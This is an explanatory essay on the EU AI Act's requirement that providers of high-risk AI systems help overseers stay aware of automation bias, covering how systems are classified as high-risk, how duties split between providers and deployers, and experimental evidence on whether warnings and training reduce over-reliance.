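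The two-person rule for remote biometric identification is similarly one-sided, in that it requires two people to confirm a match but lets one person reject it. That one-sidedness is easier to explain, though, because acting on a false match could mean arresting an innocent person.

Other policy documents express the same preference for human decisions. Griesel and Matschak report that the Commission, in its 2021 review of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, held that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum. Parliament proposed a recital in 2023 stating that AI "should not substitute human autonomy". These statements show that the legislators valued autonomy in general, but neither mentions automation bias.

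The main difficulty for the autonomy explanation is that Article 14(2), which sets out the purpose of human oversight, does not list autonomy as a separate aim beside health, safety and fundamental rights. A doctor who dismisses a correct cancer warning endangers the patient's health as much as one who accepts a false all-clear. If the legislators were willing to tolerate the first error, they did not say so in Article 14(2).

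A more practical possibility is that the Commission named automation bias simply because it is the most obvious way for human oversight to fail. This explanation does not assume any special concern for autonomy. The Act relies on overseers to catch the system's mistakes, and automation bias is the tendency that most directly stops them. An overseer who distrusts the system too much may cause plenty of harm but will still catch many of its errors.

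The two explanations have different consequences for providers. If the clause protects autonomy, a provider could defend a design that makes overseers reject more correct outputs, since people would still be making the decisions. If the clause is meant to help overseers catch errors and reduce harm, those rejections count against the design whenever they hurt someone. Article 14(2) supports the second explanation, so a provider would be unwise to treat rejections of correct outputs as harmless.

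### The biases that the clause leaves out

Laux and Ruschemeier call the Act's focus on one bias "highly selective" and "somewhat arbitrary". They point out that overseers are likely to have other biases too, including confirmation bias, algorithm aversion and availability bias, which is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In some settings, automation bias may be minor compared with these.

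Suppose a recruiter believes that graduates of one university make the best managers. The recruiter accepts a ranking tool's advice when it puts these graduates near the top and overrides it when it doesn't. This is confirmation bias, and a warning about over-reliance would not help much, because the recruiter often overrides the tool and may already feel sceptical enough. The recruiter could even take the warning as encouragement to override it more.

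Laux and Ruschemeier think it would have been sounder to counteract all cognitive bias in human oversight and leave the details to each context. But a provider told to address every known bias would struggle to know where to begin or when it had done enough, while naming one bias at least gives it a definite task. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a complaint by the legal scholars Eskridge and Ferejohn that demonstrated biases "have grown like weeds in a vacant lot", and add that researchers do not understand well how the many biases interact.

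The omission may also matter less in law than it appears. Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system, whatever might prevent them. If a provider's tests show that its interface leads recruiters to look only for evidence that confirms their first impression, the provider can't dismiss the finding by arguing that point (b) mentions only automation bias. Point (b) adds that a provider must address automation bias even if its own tests haven't revealed a problem.

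### How new is the clause?

Laux and Ruschemeier write that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is "the first norm of EU law that explicitly mentions cognitive bias". This does not rule out an earlier statute in a member state or another country. The claim is also limited to explicit mentions, and lawmakers have long taken human error into account without naming a bias, for example in rules of evidence and in the design of juries.

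They also know of no other legal obligation in the EU to make people aware of their own susceptibility to a cognitive bias. Without one, courts have no similar EU provision to guide their interpretation of Article 14(4)(b). The closest parallels they describe are efforts in American courts to make decision-makers aware of racial and gender bias, partly through reminders.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed automation bias by name in its September 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, which gives doctors recommendations about patients. The guidance explains how the FDA interprets the law but does not bind software makers. The underlying statute, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, addresses the same problem without using the term. It exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can review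 the basis for a recommendation themselves and so need not rely primarily on it.

The White House budget office also used the term in a March 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, which told agencies to train operators of certain AI systems to combat problems such as automation bias. This made the agencies that used AI responsible for the task, whereas Article 14(4)(b) makes the company that supplies the system responsible. The memorandum was not a statute, and the office replaced it in April 2025.

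## Which systems does the duty cover, and how is it shared between provider and deployer?

Article 14(4)(b) applies only to high-risk AI systems and binds only the provider by name. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the task it performs, but providers may exempt some systems of limited influence based on their own assessment. The deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias, yet Article 26, which sets out the deployer's obligations, does not mention it.

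### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist can also be high-risk, as a medical device in its own right.

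The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route in July 2026. According to its recitals, an AI system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, save time or improve performance do not count. In a lift, for example, AI that warns a technician of a dangerous door fault would be a safety component, but AI that plans the stops to shorten waiting times would not. The change does not affect the mammogram software, because it is itself the regulated product.

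The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in Section B products. The legislation for those products governs that AI instead. For products still in Section A, the Commission may now limit individual requirements of the Act where product legislation protects people equally well. To limit Article 14 in this way, the Commission would have to decide whether a product law that does not mention automation bias protects against it equally well.

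The second route, in Article 6(2), covers uses listed in Annex III. Only the specific uses on the list count, so an AI system is not high-risk merely because an employer or a court uses it. Many of the listed systems advise people who make decisions. They include tools that:

- rank job applicants;
- score a loan applicant's creditworthiness;
- help officials examine asylum and visa applications;
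- evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases;
- assist judges.

Article 14(4)(b) singles out systems of this kind with the words "in particular". Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that neither route depends on how strongly a system's design encourages over-reliance. An AI office assistant whose summaries are so fluent that nobody checks them would still fall outside the duty unless its provider intended it for a listed use.

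### The Commission's draft guidelines

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the instructions, sales material and technical documentation all count as evidence of what a provider intends. If a company sells a chatbot for every kind of office work and does not consistently exclude hiring, the chatbot can be high-risk. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment do not prevent this classification if the advertisements show recruiters using the chatbot.

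The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act* timeline. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, while the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) says there is no formal timetable. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted it. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts, although national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

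In the draft, the European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III. A ranking tool is high-risk whether a recruiter reviews each ranking or the tool rejects applicants by itself. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, says there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

The Commission's reason for this rule is that a human reviewer does not change the provider's intended purpose for the system. A concern about automation bias would lead to the same rule, because a reviewer who approves everything provides no protection, but neither the general part of the draft nor its chapter on exemptions mentions automation bias. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which would be the more natural place to discuss it.

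### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of four kinds of task. The examples here come from the Commission's draft:

- a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents into fixed folders;
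- improving the result of a completed human activity, such as flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, where the system is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a decision on public benefits.

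Human involvement matters to the exemption only as evidence that the system merely prepares or refines human work. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring that a human be involved.

The Commission also wants the four conditions read narrowly. A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case, or evaluates that case, is not preparatory. The visa tool would lose its exemption if it labelled documents as "useful" or "less useful". A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or performance at work, is always high-risk, so the applicant-ranking tool cannot be exempt. Data Protection Report notes that the Commission does treat CV parsers, which extract information from CVs, and interview-scheduling systems as exempt.

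Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. If a CV parser feeds a ranking module and together they influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law-firm summary of the Omnibus, reports that registration is still mandatory but now requires less information. No authority has to approve the assessment in advance, but market surveillance authorities can check it later and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. Unless they order this, the provider has no duty under Article 14(4)(b), and the deployer has none under Article 26(2).

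### Can people over-rely on an exempt system?

Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only supposed to support their decision. They focus on the third condition, which depends on "proper human review" but sets no standard for the reviewer or for checking that the review took place. They also doubt that anyone could prove that a system had not influenced a human decision. Article 14(4)(b) cannot solve these problems, because it stops applying once the provider has exempted the system.

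The Commission's draft, published ten months after their article, partly answers the objection. It denies the exemption to systems that recommend an outcome, so many of the tools most likely to cause commission errors remain within the duty. It also defines proper review as "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer must consider both the evidence behind the original assessment and the system's result, and the system should provide information about a discrepancy instead of only flagging it.

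Omission errors are harder to exclude, because a tool can cause them without recommending a decision. Suppose officials use the exempt legal-search tool for 1,000 benefits claims, and in 50 of them the tool fails to list an exception that would entitle the claimant to payment. Without the tool, the officials would have found the exception in 35 of those 50 cases. With it, they stop searching once they have read its list, and they find the exception in only 10. The tool has therefore led to 25 additional wrong refusals.

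The tool might still do more good than harm if it helped the officials find the right law in the other 950 cases. But the example shows that a preparatory task can influence the later assessment. Recital 53 requires the possible impact of such a task on that assessment to be very low, so an authority could argue that this tool should never have been exempt. The authority would need evidence of how the officials use the tool, which the provider's self-assessment does not have to contain.

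Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the self-assessment should refer explicitly to Article 14(4)(b), so that a provider could claim the exemption only after checking its safeguards against automation bias. They consider this legally consistent but leave open whether it would reduce the risk enough.

The Commission has not taken up the proposal in its draft, which lists four things for the assessment to contain: the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition applies, and why it does not profile people. The Commission also writes that once a condition is met, a provider need not separately assess whether any risk remains. But in the same paragraph it tells providers to interpret the conditions in light of the basic requirement that the system should not materially influence decisions. A question about over-reliance would fit there, since a system can gain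 influence over a decision when people stop checking it.

The objection to the proposal is that it would impose part of the high-risk regime on systems the legislators meant to exempt. For a program that schedules interviews, the check would be mostly paperwork. For search and anomaly-detection tools, even a short check could be useful. The provider would state what users might miss if they trusted the tool completely, and what prompts them to look further. Non-binding guidelines could only recommend this, but the Commission can amend the conditions in Article 6(3) through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

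### Who controls the causes of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier trace the provider's duty to European product safety law, which focuses on a product's supplier. This approach suits defects such as a faulty brake, which the manufacturer can fix before sale. But automation bias also depends on the conditions in which people use the product, and the supplier controls only some of these.

The causes in this table come from Laux and Ruschemeier's survey of the psychological literature, with time pressure listed separately from workload. The entries beside them are examples of what each party can influence.

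| Cause | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Layout, default settings, steps before a user can accept an output | Optional settings |
| Information | What the screen and instructions reveal about an output | Access to other evidence, such as the full case file |
| Workload | Recommended limits | Cases per overseer, other duties |
| Time pressure | Claims about speed in sales material | Deadlines and hourly targets |
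| Accountability | Logs of who accepted which output | Who answers for a bad decision, whether anyone reviews it |
| Training | Course material about the system | Whether staff take the course, and how often |
| Fatigue | How monotonous the task is | Shifts, breaks and rotation |

The provider has more influence over the interface and the information, while the deployer has more influence over workload, time pressure, accountability and fatigue. They share control over training. Personal traits such as conscientiousness also matter, and the deployer can consider them when choosing overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing candidates for susceptibility to bias as a possible measure.

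Some measures a deployer can take would reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist fewer scans per shift may prevent errors even if the radiologist has never heard of the bias. If the law required deployers only to raise awareness, it could therefore leave out some of their most useful measures.

### Do deployers also owe awareness measures?

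Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty under Article 26(2), to choose overseers with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support, includes measures against automation bias. "Necessary" most obviously means necessary for the oversight that Article 14 describes. Because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the training should cover it. They conclude that deployers must enable this awareness to the extent that deployers control the causes of the bias, a reading they consider possible and plausible.

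The main objection to a deployer duty is that Article 26 never mentions automation bias. The legislators used the term in the provider's article and could easily have repeated it in the deployer's. Laux and Ruschemeier also report that the legislators discussed shifting a significant part of oversight towards users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this. A deployer facing a fine could fairly object that it had no clear notice of such a duty. Article 26(2) also lacks the limit that Laux and Ruschemeier propose, under which the duty extends only as far as the deployer's control.

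Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it does not name any other subject of training either. If the omission excluded automation bias, it would also exclude the system's limitations and the correct interpretation of its output, and an overseer who understood neither could hardly be competent. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the training need not cover automation bias. It is stronger evidence against a general duty to remove every cause of the bias, because a limit on workload, for example, is neither competence nor training and counts as "support" only on a generous reading.

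Article 14(4)(b) concerns how the system is supplied, although *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article by Andrews for a privacy professionals' association, describes the awareness requirement as the deployer's. Deployers do have a general duty under Article 4 to support their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus softened that duty, and it does not single out automation bias.

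Data-protection law gives deployers a separate reason to address automation bias. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated result, even if a person formally had the power to override it. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have both met their oversight duties under the AI Act. A bank whose staff almost always follow the credit score could therefore face the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, however well it has trained its staff.

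### Measures that the provider specifies and the deployer carries out

Article 14(3) is a firmer basis for some deployer duties because it lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must describe these measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate steps to use the system according to those instructions. A specific instruction about automation bias can therefore bind the deployer, even though Article 26 does not mention the bias.

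Suppose the software firm's instructions for its applicant-ranking tool set a limit of 30 applications per recruiter per hour and require a refresher exercise every six months. The supermarket chain receives 2,400 applications a week, so it needs 80 hours of recruiters' time a week. It assigns one recruiter for 20 hours, which leaves 30 seconds per application, and it skips the exercise. The chain has disregarded the instructions, so an authority would not need to settle whether Article 26(2) covers automation bias.

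The result would be less clear if the instructions only told the chain to "make staff aware of automation bias". The chain would have to work out how to do that, and it is doubtful that the firm would have identified a measure at all. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so a vague instruction would give the chain a great deal of discretion.

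The firm also cannot leave the whole problem to the chain, because the firm still has its own duties under Articles 9(5) and 14(4). If it relies on a refresher exercise, it should at least supply the exercise, with sample rankings that include realistic errors. It must also choose measures that are practical for the deployer to carry out.

A provider may leave hourly limits out of the instructions because a tool that needs 80 hours of human review is harder to sell than one that needs 20. The chain could ask for a limit before buying, but it also wants to save time. The rejected applicants have the most to gain from careful review but take no part in writing the instructions.

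Some deployers will have to record how they carry out the provider's measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies and banks that use credit scoring, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they implement human oversight according to the instructions for use. A private supermarket chain that uses a hiring tool would normally not have to complete one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

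Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the provider's full duty if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. If the supermarket chain set up a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to give its own recruiters a system that meets Article 14(4)(b), even though it may have little power to change the chatbot's interface.

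## Does warning or training overseers reduce over-reliance?

Warnings and training can partly reduce over-reliance, but not for every type of error. In the most direct test, students who learned about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. Similar training had no detectable effect on professional pilots. General warnings that an AI system can be wrong have mixed results. Practice with a system's failures helps mainly against the kind of failure people practised. None of the experiments followed people through months of work, so they cannot show whether overseers "remain" aware.

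Researchers have tested three interventions:

- A general warning tells people that they may over-rely on automation, or that the system can be wrong.
- Specific information tells them when a particular system tends to err. For example, a provider might disclose that its ranking tool often underrates applicants with career breaks.
- Practice lets trainees meet the system's errors before they use it for real decisions.

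Researchers can measure the effect of a warning or training only if they give it to some participants and not to others. If everyone in a study had the same training, the study can show that people still over-rely after training, but not how much worse they would have done without it.

### Teaching students and pilots about automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the most direct test in 2000, and Skitka gives the details in the NASA report. The participants were 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used the same flight simulation as in Skitka's first experiment, and the automated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

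Skitka warned everyone, as before, that the aid could be wrong, but the rest of the training varied:

- Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map.
- Others learned that they must check every instruction.
- The remaining students learned that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. They too had to check every instruction.

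Students who were allowed but not required to check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those who had to check everything followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who had to check everything and had also learned about automation bias followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Because the last two groups had the same order to check, the explanation of the bias probably made the difference between them.

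This is evidence that awareness can help, but students who knew about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and the training did not change them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect on either type of error.

One plausible reason for the difference between the two error types is that a wrong instruction reminds people of their training. When the aid gives no alert, nothing on the screen prompts them to check the gauges. If so, awareness training helps most when something has already caught people's attention, which is when they need it least.

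In a companion simulator study with professional airline crews, published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found no effect from either training about automation bias or prompts to verify. According to Skitka, the study tested only two-person crews, with no equivalent group of pilots flying alone. The students may have improved only because they were new to the task or had been trained just before the test.

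In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is a fair summary if "prevented" means eliminated, but the student results count against reading it as a claim that training never reduces errors.

### Practising with a system that fails

People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, excluding one from the analysis. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

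The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During this training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The researchers gave the second group feedback so that they would notice the misses. The experiment therefore varied practice and held the general warning constant.

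In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error at the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Commission error at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

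The gap at the first missed fault is large, although each percentage rests on only about ten people. It disappeared at the second, probably because the other students learned the same lesson from the first real failure. In a hospital or a gas network, the first failure that an overseer misses could injure someone, which is a good reason to let it happen in a training simulation, where it harms no one.

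Practice with faults that the aid missed did not make students less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. They had learned to look at the system when the aid gave no alarm, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which trainees encountered wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more carefully than people who had only been told that failures might occur, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

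Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of an automated aid. For the applicant-ranking tool, this would mean showing recruiters a weak applicant near the top of the list and a strong one near the bottom. A recruiter who has practised only with overrated applicants may still never check the bottom of the list for underrated ones.

More checking would not have prevented every commission error either. About 80% of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked all the relevant readings, but the other 20% had checked everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and still accepted its diagnosis.

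### A warning in a hiring tool

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the recruiter's situation. In it, 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, acted as human resources professionals. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants' suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

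One group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that AI had evaluated the applications, that studies had found errors in similar systems, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. This general warning about the system did not mention automation bias or the dashboard's particular errors.

The warning led to some extra checking. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the unwarned group. For the second, they spent about 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the unwarned group. The groups did not differ significantly on most of the other measures of checking.

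The extra checking did not lead to significantly better choices for either job. Of the five suitable applicants for each job, the warned group found 4.39 on average both times, while the unwarned group found 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. These scores combine the two types of error, so they do not show whether the warning had different effects on choosing overrated applicants and overlooking the underrated one.

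This null result is only weak evidence that warnings don't work, because the task was easy. Every group found more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing harder tasks under a heavier workload. Participants who looked at more detail tended to choose better, but this may partly reflect their diligence or skill.

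More troublingly, the warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale against 3.72. A provider that only asked recruiters whether its warning had improved their decisions could therefore get an encouraging answer even if the decisions had not changed.

Kupfer and colleagues also told a third group that they were responsible for the decision under the GDPR and would have to justify it afterwards. This did not significantly increase checking or correct choices. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that making pilots accountable for their performance also had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this does not show that a provider can make overseers feel accountable with a notice.

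### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

A provider can add a standing disclaimer at almost no cost, and it can help in some tasks. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an online experiment with 400 people in the United States. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

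For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Other groups saw redesigned advice, and a control group saw the advice alone. The logic advice was right half the time, and the researchers varied the quality of the estimates in a similar way.

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer were less likely to switch to a wrong answer that the advice suggested and more likely to accept a right one. The disclaimer brought no such improvement on the estimation task, and it did not significantly raise the accuracy of final answers in either task. Because the experiment measured responses to explicit advice, it provides evidence about commission errors but not omission errors.

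Bo and colleagues doubt that the benefit would last, since users may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice, which is too few to test this. Participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which many real tools do not require.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with false answers from AI. It reports that when Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes, the warning did not change how far the students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

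Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that few studies measure all three. This distinction helps explain the hiring dashboard results, where the warning made people doubt and check more but did not improve their choices. A disclaimer may even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of stated trust, some of the 52 respondents took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest.

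### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Over-reliance can persist even after 20 hours of training. All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, had taken a course of that length on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

The physicians all practised in Pakistan and had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Qazi and colleagues randomly chose half the physicians to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The other half received error-free advice.

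Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice also made them less likely to name the right diagnosis as their first choice (76.1% against 90.5%). The trial's results do not separate omission errors from commission errors.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course and only the quality of the AI advice varied, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It may have been useless, or untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14. The results do show that a provider can't treat completion of a course as proof that overseers will catch errors. Some of the 14-point gap may also come from correct advice raising physicians' scores. Without a group that had no AI advice, the trial can't show how much of the gap is harm from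 the errors.

### Telling people when the system errs

Specific information about an AI's weaknesses lets people focus their doubt on the outputs that most deserve it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 online participants who classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by landscape, or photographs of birds by species. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with warnings about the kinds of item the AI did badly on.

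Each participant classified 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one set of five difficult items and 20% of another. In the bird task, for instance, it often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. The researchers had told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate overall. For difficult items, the third group of participants also saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

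People given these messages classified reviews and birds more accurately than people working without AI. The difference was not significant in the satellite task, where people were already about 90% accurate on their own. In all three tasks, the group given the messages was not significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the AI's answers.

The messages helped people catch the AI's errors in just one of the six groups of difficult items, the woodpeckers. Participants could tell the two species apart when they worked alone, but without a warning they tended to accept the AI's wrong answers. With the warning, they went back to judging for themselves. Accepting a wrong answer is a commission error, and the experiment did not test omission errors.

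People working alone classified only 56% of the hotel reviews correctly, barely better than guessing, so those warned that the AI was probably wrong had little else to rely on. Each review was either real or fake, so when the AI was 20% accurate, they could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. They did not do this consistently enough to improve. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that information about errors must be actionable, meaning that it helps people decide both whether to override the AI and what to do instead.

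Blanchard and colleagues consider such descriptions more promising than general warnings, and write that the descriptions improved people's handling of errors in all three tasks. The detailed results are more modest, and support giving overseers specific information when they have the skill to find the right answer, as a radiologist or an experienced recruiter may.

Stronger evidence comes from physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. All of the physicians had AI training, but only half were shown the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and a rating of how likely each recommendation was to be right. The rating was the average of assessments by three other language models, and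 was displayed as a number and a coloured traffic light.

Physicians with this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the plausible range is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). The trial shows what specific information can add to training, but it can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings of individual cases. The ratings probably mattered more, because physicians can't tell from a single accuracy figure which recommendation to doubt. As in the earlier trial, the result is a combined score that doesn't distinguish omission errors from commission errors.

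The traffic light is both an interface feature and a piece of information. It also depends on the other models being right. If they all made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could strengthen automation bias.

### Why knowing about the bias may not help

An overseer can know about automation bias and still not think of it at the right moment. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the bias to attention, which may explain this. A student in Skitka's experiment who could define an omission error might still have been watching the moving target when a gauge turned red. Teaching people about the bias does not free up any attention, which fits the finding that training left omission errors unchanged.

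Overseers may also believe the warning but think it applies to other people. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others the "bias blind spot". A recruiter might agree that people over-rely on rankings and sincerely add that she always makes up her own mind. None of the experiments on warnings tested this explanation directly, but some of their results show that self-assessment is unreliable. The warned participants in the hiring experiment wrongly thought they had decided better. In some conditions of Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

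Overseers can also tire of repeated warnings. If a tool is right 95% of the time and shows the same warning with every output, 19 out of 20 warnings appear beside a correct output, and overseers learn that nothing usually happens when they ignore the message. Both Bo and colleagues and Cabrera and colleagues mention this kind of fatigue, which researchers know from alarms in other settings. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting warnings to errors that are common or have serious consequences.

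A provider therefore has to decide how often to warn, because overseers may forget a single warning but may stop reading one that appears every time. Kupfer and colleagues recommend regular reminders and suggest that a tool could deliberately show some errors and point them out when users overlook them, but they tested neither idea. The results on practice make the second idea plausible, since experiencing a missed fault changed behaviour far more than hearing about one.

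Finally, an overseer may think of the bias, look for evidence and still trust the system over that evidence, as did the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis after seeing all the relevant readings. This can be reasonable in a difficult case, because a tool that is usually right may deserve more weight than one's own uncertain reading of the facts. But an overseer can't learn from a general warning when that stops being true.

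### When a warning causes more errors than it prevents

An invented example illustrates Laux and Ruschemeier's concern about over-correction. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. The overseer catches 20 of these but also rejects 19 right ones, which leaves 49 errors instead of 50.

Suppose a strongly worded warning makes the overseer more suspicious of everything. The overseer now catches 30 of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 95 of the right ones. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 40%, while under-reliance rises from 2% to 10%. Total errors rise from 49 to 115 (20 + 95), more than the 50 the tool would have caused without an overseer.

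The warning prevents 10 errors of over-reliance but adds 76 errors of under-reliance. It might still be worthwhile, but only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 7.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

In cancer screening, a missed tumour may well be more than 7.6 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan. But in decisions on disability benefits, rejecting a correct recommendation to pay can harm the claimant as much as accepting a wrong recommendation to refuse.

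The break-even point also depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. The following table assumes that, whatever the tool's error rate, the warning raises the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches by 20 percentage points and the share of right outputs the overseer rejects by 8 points.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Extra wrong outputs caught | Extra right outputs rejected | Accepting a wrong output must cost more than |
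|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 times as much |
| 250 | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times as much |
| 50 | 10 | 76 | 7.6 times as much |
| 10 | 2 | 79 | about 40 times as much |

Half of the advice was wrong in both Bo and colleagues' logic experiment and the 2026 trial with physicians. A warning that improves decisions under those conditions could make them worse with a tool that is wrong once in 20 cases. The table is only a guide, because overseers would probably react differently to a more accurate tool. A provider should still test its warning at a realistic error rate.

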